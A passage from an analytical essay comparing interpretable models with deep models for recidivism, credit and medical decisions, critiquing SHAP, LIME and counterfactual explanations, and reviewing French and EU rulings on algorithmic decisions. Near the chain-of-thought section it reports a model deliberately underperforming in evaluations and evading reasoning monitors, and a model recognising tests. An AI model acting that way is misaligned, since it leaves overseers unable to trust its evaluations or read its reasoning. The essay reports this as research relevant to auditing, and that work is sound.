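The best-known test of Rudin's claim uses records from Broward County, Florida, where courts gave defendants scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool with more than 130 entries. Angelino and colleagues compared these scores with short CORELS rule lists based on age, sex and prior offences. They divided 6,907 complete records into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, using rule lists built from the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the person would be charged with a new crime within two years. On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two points between tests, so the half-point difference is weak evidence that the rule lists are more accurate.

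In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted recidivism about as accurately as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports accuracies of 66.6% for their seven-feature logistic regression and 65.4% for COMPAS. When Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS was 65% accurate and their own logistic regression was 68% accurate.

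These figures are strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about deep models, because COMPAS is not one. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and that its documentation suggests the tool would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool with a long questionnaire was no more accurate than a short public rule.

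Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other algorithms, including random forests and boosting, on the same data and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but none of the eight was a deep network. Farid says in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that the more complicated algorithms he and Dressel built with this data never improved on age and prior convictions.

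All these models may have reached the limit of what can be predicted from the records. About 48% of the defendants in Dressel and Farid's data reoffended, so predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right in about 52% of cases, which is not far below an accuracy of 66%.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they rank people by risk. Only 11% of the Broward defendants were rearrested for a violent crime. In predicting this, COMPAS and the logistic regression of Lin and colleagues both scored 89%, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested for one. Lin and colleagues therefore measured how well models ranked people by risk. In data from a southwestern state, where 9% returned to prison, they added ten facts on matters such as work and drug use to a logistic regression. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its ranking improved. The half of the group it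 ranked riskiest included 80% of those who returned to prison, compared with 74% for the official risk tool. A claim that a simpler model loses no accuracy should therefore come with a measure of ranking.

### Loans and other tabular data

The most common measure of how well a model ranks cases is the *AUC* (area under the curve). For loans, it is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

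In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO published a dataset with 23 features for a competition. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then to explain it, apparently on the assumption that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin's group entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues later compared several methods on ten test sets:

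| Model | Interpretable | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine | No | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 ± 0.022 |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Neural network with 8 layers | No | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |

A support vector machine compares each applicant with selected past cases, and people cannot easily follow how the version in the table does this. Even smaller models were nearly as accurate. A tree with seven leaves was right in about 72% of cases, and an additive model with 11 features was right in 72.3%. Both took seconds to compute.

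The deep network had no advantage here, but advocates of interpretable models ran the comparison, and their own model came first. Rudin herself has complained that researchers tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones. The dataset is also small, with roughly 10,000 people, and seems to come from an unusually risky group, since about half defaulted. One of the 23 features is an existing external risk estimate, so some of the work of predicting risk may have been done before any of these models were trained. On the other hand, the organizers were not trying to help interpretable models.

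Results are similar for older deep networks in broader comparisons. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) ran 19 methods on 176 datasets. On many of them, the difference between neural networks and boosted trees was negligible, or mattered less than lightly tuning the boosted trees. Boosted trees are not interpretable either, so they also need to be compared with additive models. Nori and colleagues report that their explainable boosting machine, an additive model, reached an AUC of 0.928 at predicting high income from a standard set of census records. Boosted trees did about equally well, while logistic regression reached only 0.907. This fits Rudin's view that models often need curves rather than straight lines, but often need nothing more complex.

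Tabular foundation models are a newer challenge to her view. The best known is TabPFN, a deep network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. A user gives it a table of past cases and new ones, and it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested it on datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. On 29 classification datasets, its average normalized AUC was 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees.

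The 0.187 difference is between normalized scores, which set the worst method in the comparison to 0 and the best to 1 on each dataset. Suppose the methods' real AUCs on a loan dataset run from 0.780 to 0.800. A normalized difference of 0.187 then corresponds to a real difference of less than 0.004. On another dataset, the real difference could be much larger. The scores show that TabPFN usually does better, but a lender would still have to measure the real difference on its own records and compare TabPFN with a good additive model as well as boosted trees.

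TabPFN also weakens one step in the argument from noise. That argument assumes that developers start from nothing and must choose a simpler class of models because complex ones overfit a small dataset. TabPFN has already learned from its artificial datasets which patterns are plausible, so it can be very complex and still avoid overfitting. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they cannot. That now seems too strong for tabular data in general, even if it remains true of many loan and crime datasets. There may still be a simple model that is nearly as good as TabPFN, because the map argument does not depend on the training method.

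### What a gap means for 100,000 applicants

On the FICO data, the comparison least favourable to interpretable models is between the seven-leaf tree, with 72% accuracy, and the support vector machine, the best of the black boxes, with 72.7%. Out of 100,000 applicants, the tree misclassifies 28,000 and the support vector machine 27,300. If half of each model's errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, the tree wrongly refuses 14,000 people, 350 more than the support vector machine.

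Using the two-layer additive model in place of the deep network instead raises accuracy from 72.2% to 73.8%, which means 1,600 fewer errors and, on the same assumption, 800 fewer wrong refusals. Both differences are uncertain because results varied between test sets by about two points, or 1,000 wrong refusals.

Each of these models wrongly refuses between 13,000 and 14,000 people, far more than the difference between any two of them. They also do not all refuse the same people. If two models each make 28,000 errors but share only 24,000 of them, each is wrong about 4,000 people whom the other gets right. The lender's choice between these two equally accurate models then decides the outcome for 8,000 applicants.

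### Images, speech and free text

Deep models have a much clearer advantage with images, sound and language. Rudin gives two reasons: the model has to build its own features from raw inputs such as pixels, and these problems have little noise, since a photograph that shows a chair always shows a chair. In noisier problems, simple models fall less far behind because complex models can't predict chance events either.

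A readable formula can still work on images in easy cases. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) describes a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using a single weight for each pixel. Dark pixels at the left and right edges count towards a zero. This works because every digit is centered in its image. A chair may be anywhere in a photograph and seen from any side, so no fixed weight for a pixel makes sense.

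A standard test for free text is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Socher and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2013 that a simple model that adds up a weight for each word was right in 81.8% of cases. In 2018 Google's deep language model BERT reached 94.9%. The simple model's weights faithfully explain every result, but scoring words separately misses that "not bad at all" is praise. The gap of 13 percentage points means about 13,000 more errors per 100,000 sentences, compared with 700 for the worst case in the loan data. An agency that wanted to sort benefit claims by the text of applicants' letters would have reason to worry about a loss of that size.

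Interpretable designs for images have narrowed the gap. A *prototype network* is a deep network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. Rudin, whose group developed the design, says these networks are about as accurate as the deep networks they came from. In the original tests on bird photographs, they lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues graded knee X-rays about as well as an ordinary network, but on bird photographs the best of them misclassified about 20%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

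The stakes are higher with mammograms. Mirai is a deep model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) keeps Mirai's first layers and replaces the rest with a comparison between the left and right breast, so that a radiologist can see which difference in tissue raised the predicted risk. For cancer within one year, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. The loss is real, but the simpler calculation keeps most of Mirai's predictive power.

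Prototype networks and AsymMirai, like concept bottleneck models, are only partly interpretable, because a deep network still determines how similar two image areas are. If a law accepted only models that a person can work through from start to finish, none of these models would qualify, and the loss of accuracy on images would be much greater than these figures.

Future cancer is also a noisy outcome, since one woman may develop it while another with a similar mammogram does not, but nobody could predict it from raw pixels with a short formula. Noise alone therefore doesn't ensure that a simple model will do well. To judge where excluding deep models would greatly reduce accuracy, it seems more useful to ask whether people already have meaningful features to work with than whether the outcome is noisy. Rudin and colleagues themselves allow exceptions to their preference for interpretable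 models, including tasks where no practical interpretable model exists.

### Tested accuracy in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues that where deep models are still more accurate, that accuracy can matter more than explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors rely on such drugs because studies have shown their effects.

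Good explanations have also misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors suppressed them with drugs. A large American trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, careful tests of a system's accuracy on a well-defined task can be a better safeguard than an account of how it works. Excluding a deep model harms patients if it finds cancers that an interpretable model misses.

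The main reply is that a test measures accuracy only under its own conditions. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a deep network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same systems but 0.815 on images from a third hospital. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the two systems than in the other, and the network could identify an image's source almost perfectly. Rudin mentions one clue it used, the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Unlike a drug, a model like this may stop working when a hospital buys new equipment.

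London's argument partly holds in this example. Zech and colleagues discovered the problem by testing the network at another hospital, the kind of check London recommends, and they found clues to its cause even though the model was deep. An interpretable model can also lose accuracy when conditions change, but a doctor who reads "portable machine: plus 3 points" can object before anybody is harmed, while a test reveals the error only if somebody thinks to test in the right place.

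The argument is harder to apply to loans. A hospital can often compare a model's result with a biopsy within days, but a lender may wait two years to see who defaults, and by then the economy may have changed. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can measure its model's accuracy only on applicants whom it or an earlier system accepted.

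## Whether a deep model can be explained one decision at a time

If someone could extract a faithful explanation of a deep model's decision afterwards, a lender using the model could still tell each refused applicant why. A rule that allows only interpretable models would then offer much less. With the most common post hoc methods, the lender runs the model as often as it likes on altered versions of an applicant's file and checks how the output changes.

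### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of joint work among people whose contributions depend on one another. Applied to Ana's refusal, his method compares her with a reference applicant, called the *baseline*, and divides the difference in estimated risk among the entries in her file. Suppose the two files differ only in the missed payment and the level of debts. The bank runs its deep model on both files and on the two possible mixtures:

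| Entries taken from Ana's file | Estimated risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline applicant) | 4% |
| Missed payment only | 6% |
| Debts only | 7% |
| Both (Ana) | 14% |

If the bank switches the missed payment first, it adds 2 percentage points and the debts then add 8. If it switches the debts first, they add 3 and the missed payment adds 7. The Shapley value of an entry is its average over the possible orders, which is 4.5 points for the missed payment and 5.5 for the debts. Together they make up the whole difference of 10 points. For n features, the value of feature i is

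φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S come from Ana's file and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million mixed files, so SHAP, the best-known software for this, usually runs the model on a sample of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how one decision can get several different explanations, and this sampling is one reason.

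The values correctly divide the difference between Ana and this baseline, but they do not show what would happen if one entry changed. The missed payment has a value of 4.5 points, yet deleting it would lower Ana's risk by 7 points, because the model gives debts more weight when there is also a missed payment.

This matters if lenders use Shapley values to write refusal letters. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed such a procedure, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of what such a letter could leave out. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent applications for credit add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally,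 giving 2 to each factor, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. Correcting the card use alone would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed entries. If the card entry is wrong, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking entries by how much correcting each one alone would change the result can miss the entries responsible. If a penalty applies when either of two entries is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either entry.

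Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. It applies to methods, including SHAP, that meet two conditions. The values for one decision must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and the values for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the values for each. For models as flexible as neural networks, these methods can be no better than random guessing for working out how the model behaves. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 4% for debts of €2,000, 15% for €11,000 and 14% for €12,000. With €2,000 as the baseline, an applicant's debts of €12,000 get a value of +10 points, although paying off €1,000 would raise the estimated risk. The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common in credit models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly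 what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out.

### Which applicant to compare with

In tabular data there is rarely a neutral baseline, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, so somebody has to choose one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained boosted trees on simulated credit records and explained each refusal with two comparison groups. One was a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. The other contained the just-passing applicants whose records the model's trees sorted most like the refused applicant's. The main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. One of them had a seriously overdue account and used 53% of her credit limit. The table gives the contributions to the difference in log-odds between her and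 each group:

| Comparison group | Late payments | Use of cards and similar credit | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
| Similar records | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

Everyone in the second group had also been late with payments, so her own lateness accounted for less of the difference. They used only 27% of their limits on average, so her card use accounted for more. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulation, the main reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. In their data, the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

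*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that dependence on the baseline is not a failure as long as the baseline is reported with the values, because different baselines answer different questions. That seems right, and the ranking of Tomas's reasons also depended on the comparison, even though his lender used a simple formula. But if Tomas has the formula, he can redo the calculation with any comparison he likes, while Ana has only the numbers the bank chose to send her. A regulator could narrow the bank's choice by prescribing a baseline. Shanklin and colleagues think the best baseline for a refusal letter is an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the letter should show where the refused applicant fell short.

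Retraining can also change the reasons. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are closely related. When developers retrain it 20 times with different random starting points, SHAP can rank income first in about half the versions and the debt ratio first in the others. SHAP calculates the values correctly for each version, and the paper does not attribute the difference to SHAP. Tomas's lender had the same problem with its two months of card use, so this finding does not support restricting the class of models.

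### Local surrogate models

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the deep model for files close to one person's. The best-known program, LIME, makes many altered copies of the file, runs the deep model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. It looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the deep model and x′ is an altered file. The weight π(x′) is larger for files closer to the applicant's, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. A common version of SHAP minimizes the same kind of expression with different weights and a different penalty (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*).

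A surrogate approximates the deep model's behavior near one applicant, and the result depends on what counts as near. Suppose a model estimates a risk of 8% for debts up to €10,000 and 14% for anything higher, and Ana owes €12,000. A surrogate fitted to debts between €11,000 and €13,000 would show no effect of debt, while one fitted to debts between zero and €24,000 would show a large effect. Neither would show the jump at €10,000, which Ana would most want to know about.

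### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed *counterfactual explanations* for automated decisions under the GDPR. These are what-if statements such as "with an income of €32,000 you would have been approved". To produce one, the software searches for the approved file x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) from the applicant's file x. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) describes x′ as the "closest world" with a different outcome.

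The bank can check such a statement by running the model once, so the statement can be exactly true of a deep model, while a surrogate is only approximately true. However, the statement covers only one alternative. Ana's risk would be 6% with lower debts, so the bank could truthfully tell her that she would then have been approved, and she would never learn about the false missed payment.

A decision usually has many counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would have reversed it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 for each person in a standard German dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. Which one is closest depends on how the developers measure distance, for example whether €1,000 of income counts for more than a year at the same address. A counterfactual that works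 with one model may also fail with another. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked with boosted trees also worked with a logistic regression. An applicant who makes the suggested changes and reapplies after the lender has replaced its model could be refused again.

### Different methods, different reasons

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used post hoc explanation methods at work. Twenty-one had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

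To measure the problem, Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on seven facts about defendants from the COMPAS data and explained its predictions with six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the facts were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The conflicts were worse on the German loan data, perhaps because it includes more facts about each person. The conflicts for neural networks were similar to those for logistic regression or stronger. Because the methods conflicted even on logistic regression, depth cannot be the only cause. But anyone who doubts an explanation of a logistic regression can check it against the model's weights.

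When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing. Measuring faithfulness directly does not settle which explanation to choose either, because the tests can disagree. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has either a missed payment or high debts, and an applicant has both, but her refusal letter mentions only the missed payment. One test, *sufficiency*, keeps the stated reason and removes everything else. The model still refuses her, so the letter gets the highest score. Another test, *comprehensiveness*, gives the letter the lowest score, because the model also refuses her when only the stated reason is removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

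*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods give more similar results. This would make refusal letters more consistent, but similar explanations can still be wrong. The approach would also constrain the model during training for the sake of explanation, which is a mild version of what Rudin recommends.

### How a lender can influence the explanation

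LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial files, and Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest owner can exploit this. LIME adds random noise to a person's data, which may produce somebody with 4.3 prior offences. SHAP combines entries from different people, and some of the combinations look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish such files from real ones. It sent real files to a model that decided only by race, or only by gender in the loan data, and sent artificial files to a harmless model that ignored both.

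The combined system therefore discriminated against every real applicant while the explanation software mostly examined the harmless model. On the German loan data, the harmless model used the size of loan instalments relative to income. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any test case.

This is fraud, and an inspector who could read the source code might find it. Bordt and colleagues worry more about choices that nobody could call fraudulent. The lender decides which explanation method to use, with what settings and comparison data, and which of several equally accurate models to explain. In one of their examples, four standard methods produced visibly different explanations of the same prediction about one person's income. A lender that expects a complaint can choose the method that makes its decision hardest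 to challenge, and an outsider has no correct explanation to compare it with.

Bordt and colleagues also trained one classifier on real breast cancer data and another on the same data with random diagnoses. The two classifiers' SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart, so an explanation that looks plausible is poor evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision, so even a better explanation method could not find one. Some simple models also have no unique ranking of reasons, as Tomas's interaction term showed, but people who disagree about the ranking can still inspect the whole calculation. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this with parties whose interests conflict.

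### Reasons written by language models

A language model can assess an application that includes letters and other free text, and write out its reasoning before answering. This *chain of thought* looks like the explanation an applicant wants, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its decision. Researchers can test this by changing one fact in many applications, seeing whether the decisions change, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions that fact.

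*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports a loan-approval test of two models built from the same base model, one trained to reason at length (QwQ-32B) and the other a standard chat model. Each had three biases that affected its decisions without appearing in its reasoning. An earlier experiment by Chua and Evans (2025) had results more favourable to reasoning models. They inserted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and reasoning models acknowledged the influence of such hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. The results probably differ because a hint is explicit text, while a bias is spread through what the model has learned and is harder to put into words. The loan test is closer to what a refused applicant would face, although it compared only two models.

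Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6, and even at 0.6, bias in the reasoning accounts for only 36% of the variation in bias in the answer. A compliance officer who checked only the written reasoning for bias would miss many biased answers.

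Newer models have not solved the problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people or programs that read its reasoning are less able to detect what it is doing. Astra has more control over the content of its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes avoid detection during sabotage tasks.

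These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and they do not concern loans. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company also found no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The results are indirectly relevant to a refused applicant. If a model can control its written reasoning, the text is not a reliable record of how it reached a decision, and a bank could instruct the model to give respectable reasons. OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

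### Looking inside the model

One alternative is to examine the numbers inside the model while it works. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a technique called the *Jacobian lens*. At each layer, a language model stores a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. The lens estimates how small changes in these numbers would affect the words the model might produce at that point or later. For layer ℓ it calculates

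J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over many positions in 1,000 texts, where h_final is the list of numbers in the last layer. To examine a new case, the researcher multiplies the numbers at layer ℓ by J_ℓ and converts the result into a score for every word or word fragment the model knows. The highest scores form a short, readable list.

The list can include words the model never writes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list, although neither word was in the request or the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". The words "fake" and "fictional" had indicated that the model recognized a test. When the researchers removed the numbers associated with those two words, the model showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before. This is stronger evidence than a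 correlation, because changing the model's internals changed its behaviour.

Such a list is far from a reason Ana could use. Suppose a bank's language model refuses her and the lens shows "unemployed", although unemployment appears nowhere in her file. An auditor should investigate. But Ana would not know which entry suggested unemployment, how much it counted against her, or whether she would otherwise have been approved. To find that out, the bank would have to change entries and run the model again.

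Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it detects only concepts that match a single word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The lens cannot show most of what the model represents, and the model can still do a good deal of automatic inference when the researchers suppress the part the lens can show. A bias could therefore affect a decision without appearing on the list. The technique also needs a vocabulary, so it would not work on a deep network that turns 23 credit features into a single risk estimate.

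### When an approximate reason is enough

Wachter and colleagues argue that explanations should help people understand, contest or change decisions, and that counterfactuals can do this without a full account of the model. Their argument is convincing when Ana needs to correct wrong data, because she does not need exact weights to do so. Shanklin and colleagues note that official guidance on the American notice rule similarly does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

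A bank with a deep model could do better than an approximate ranking. It could replace the entries in a refused file one at a time with more favourable values, run the model again after each change, and list every entry whose replacement reversed the decision. With 23 features this takes 23 runs. Trying every pair takes another 253 and would also reveal penalties that apply when either of two entries is bad. The bank would still have to choose the replacement values, but for a missed payment the choice is obvious. Ana's letter would then say that the model would have approved her without the missed payment, and this would be exactly true. She would have to trust that the bank had run the test, unless a regulator could repeat it.

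Approximate explanations are also useful to people who share the model owner's goals. Bordt and colleagues accept that developers can use them to look for faults and that scientists can use them to find ideas to test. If an explanation wrongly suggests that a network relies on a label in an X-ray, the developers lose only an afternoon checking it.

Bordt and colleagues recommend ignoring the explanations when checking for discrimination. An examiner who can run the model should test it directly on many cases, for instance by comparing how often it refuses men and women. This weakens the case for post hoc explanations, but also one argument for banning deep models, because the test works on them too.

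An applicant who accepts the data but objects to the rule is in a harder position. If the bank used a table of points, Ana could argue that 40 points is too much for one missed payment. With the deep model, the bank can show her that the missed payment raised her estimated risk from 7% to 14%, but it cannot give her a rule that explains why one missed payment should double the estimate.

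## How laws restrict the kind of model

A legislature could list the kinds of model that may decide about people, so that refused applicants can argue with the rule itself. The best-known laws in France, the EU and the United States do not do this. French and EU judges have excluded algorithms that change their own rules. Other laws require organizations to explain each decision, which can rule out some models without naming any.

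### Decisions by French public bodies

In 2018 the French parliament let public bodies make more kinds of individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before the Conseil constitutionnel, which checks French statutes against the constitution. They argued that a public body stops judging the individual case when it leaves the decision to an algorithm. They also objected to self-learning algorithms, which revise their own rules. With these, they said, the public body cannot know which rules the algorithm applied to a given person, nobody can publish the rules in advance, and the government has handed its power to make rules to software.

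The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law. The judges read it as allowing an algorithm to apply only rules and criteria that the public body has defined in advance. They also relied on several conditions. The public body must state in each decision that it used an algorithm, and must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't describe them without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. People must be able to appeal to the administration, and whoever handles the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

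The remaining condition is that a public body must have enough command of its algorithm, including any changes to it, to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil constitutionnel concluded from this that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

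Suppose a town allocates nursery places with a points table that gives single parents 12 points. The software refits the table to new data each night, and one night it lowers that figure to 9. The town may fully automate its decisions with the table only if an official checks and approves each new version before the town uses it.

The town could instead train a deep network in January and leave it unchanged all year. The ban does not cover this network because it never revises its rules. But the town would still have to explain in detail how it handled a particular family's application, and would struggle to do so. The duty to explain therefore seems to restrict deep models more than the ban that the judges derived from it.

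Both apply only where the algorithm decides alone, so this ruling does not stop the town from using either model if an official takes a genuine part in each decision.

### Screening air passengers

Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data on every passenger who enters or leaves the EU by air to a national *passenger information unit*. The data include the itinerary, contact details, method of payment and baggage. Software compares each record with databases, such as lists of wanted people, or with *pre-determined criteria*, which describe patterns that suggest terrorism or serious crime. These criteria are meant to identify people whom nobody yet suspects. If the software finds a match, a staff member must review it before the unit may pass the data to the police or another authority.

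After the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the directive, the CJEU upheld it in 2022 but interpreted it narrowly. Because the criteria must be pre-determined, a unit may not use self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

The Court also reasoned that artificial intelligence can be so opaque that nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, which would make individual review of the match pointless. The passenger might also lose her right to an effective remedy, because she could hardly show that a match was discriminatory if nobody knew what had produced it. On this view, human review cannot make up for an opaque model, because the reviewer needs to see the reason for the match.

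The review matters because most matches are wrong. The CJEU cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when reviewers found that at least five out of six people whom the software identified were false matches. The figure covers matches with databases as well as with criteria, and it is accurate only if the reviewers were right. It does not include offenders whom the software missed.

Software that looks for something rare often produces a high share of false matches. Suppose a million passengers include 120 offenders, and the software flags 100 of them along with 500 innocent people. It has wrongly flagged only one innocent passenger in 2,000, yet five out of six matches are false. Readable criteria would not change this, although they would help staff see quickly why a match was wrong.

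Critics thought the Court should have gone further. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls it regrettable that the directive survived in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, cites the Court's own warning that a high rate of false matches may make a screening system unsuitable or disproportionate.

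The Court set demanding conditions for both the criteria and the reviewers. The criteria must include circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as against her. For example, a points table might add points for paying cash for a ticket booked on the day of the flight and subtract points for a return flight with her children. Units must review the criteria regularly and use what they have learned to reduce false matches. They may not use criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin or religion, or neutral criteria that put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

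Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective standards for checking a match, and the unit must keep records of each review. If the reviewer finds no reasonable suspicion, the unit may not pass the match on. The police or other authority must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's when they differ.

Passengers have a weaker right to information than loan applicants. The authority does not have to show a passenger the criteria during the administrative procedure, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If she goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. If a unit had used a deep network, the judges might not be able to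 see why it flagged her, even if the unit gave them every parameter.

### How far the passenger ruling extends

The key sentence of the judgment excludes "self-learning systems ('machine learning'), capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment and its criteria. The words after the comma could describe all machine learning or only the kind the Court wanted to exclude. One commentary on Verfassungsblog calls the passage ambiguous, but interprets it as implying that units may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. A second Verfassungsblog piece also calls the scope of the ban debatable, but says the Court clearly requires meaningful human intervention. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the passage as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the initial criteria.

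On the narrowest reading, a unit could train a deep network on past cases, freeze it, and use it until somebody approved a new version. That fits the words about modification but does not address the Court's concern about opacity, because freezing a network does not make it readable. On the widest reading, a unit could not use machine learning at all. It would have to reject even a list of four readable rules if software such as CORELS had found them, although staff could check every match against the list in seconds.

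Under a reading based on the Court's reasons, a model would be allowed only if a person had reviewed and fixed the criteria and staff could see which of them produced a match. This would allow the CORELS list but not the frozen network. That seems the most sensible result, but it is not clear from the sentence itself.

### American credit refusals

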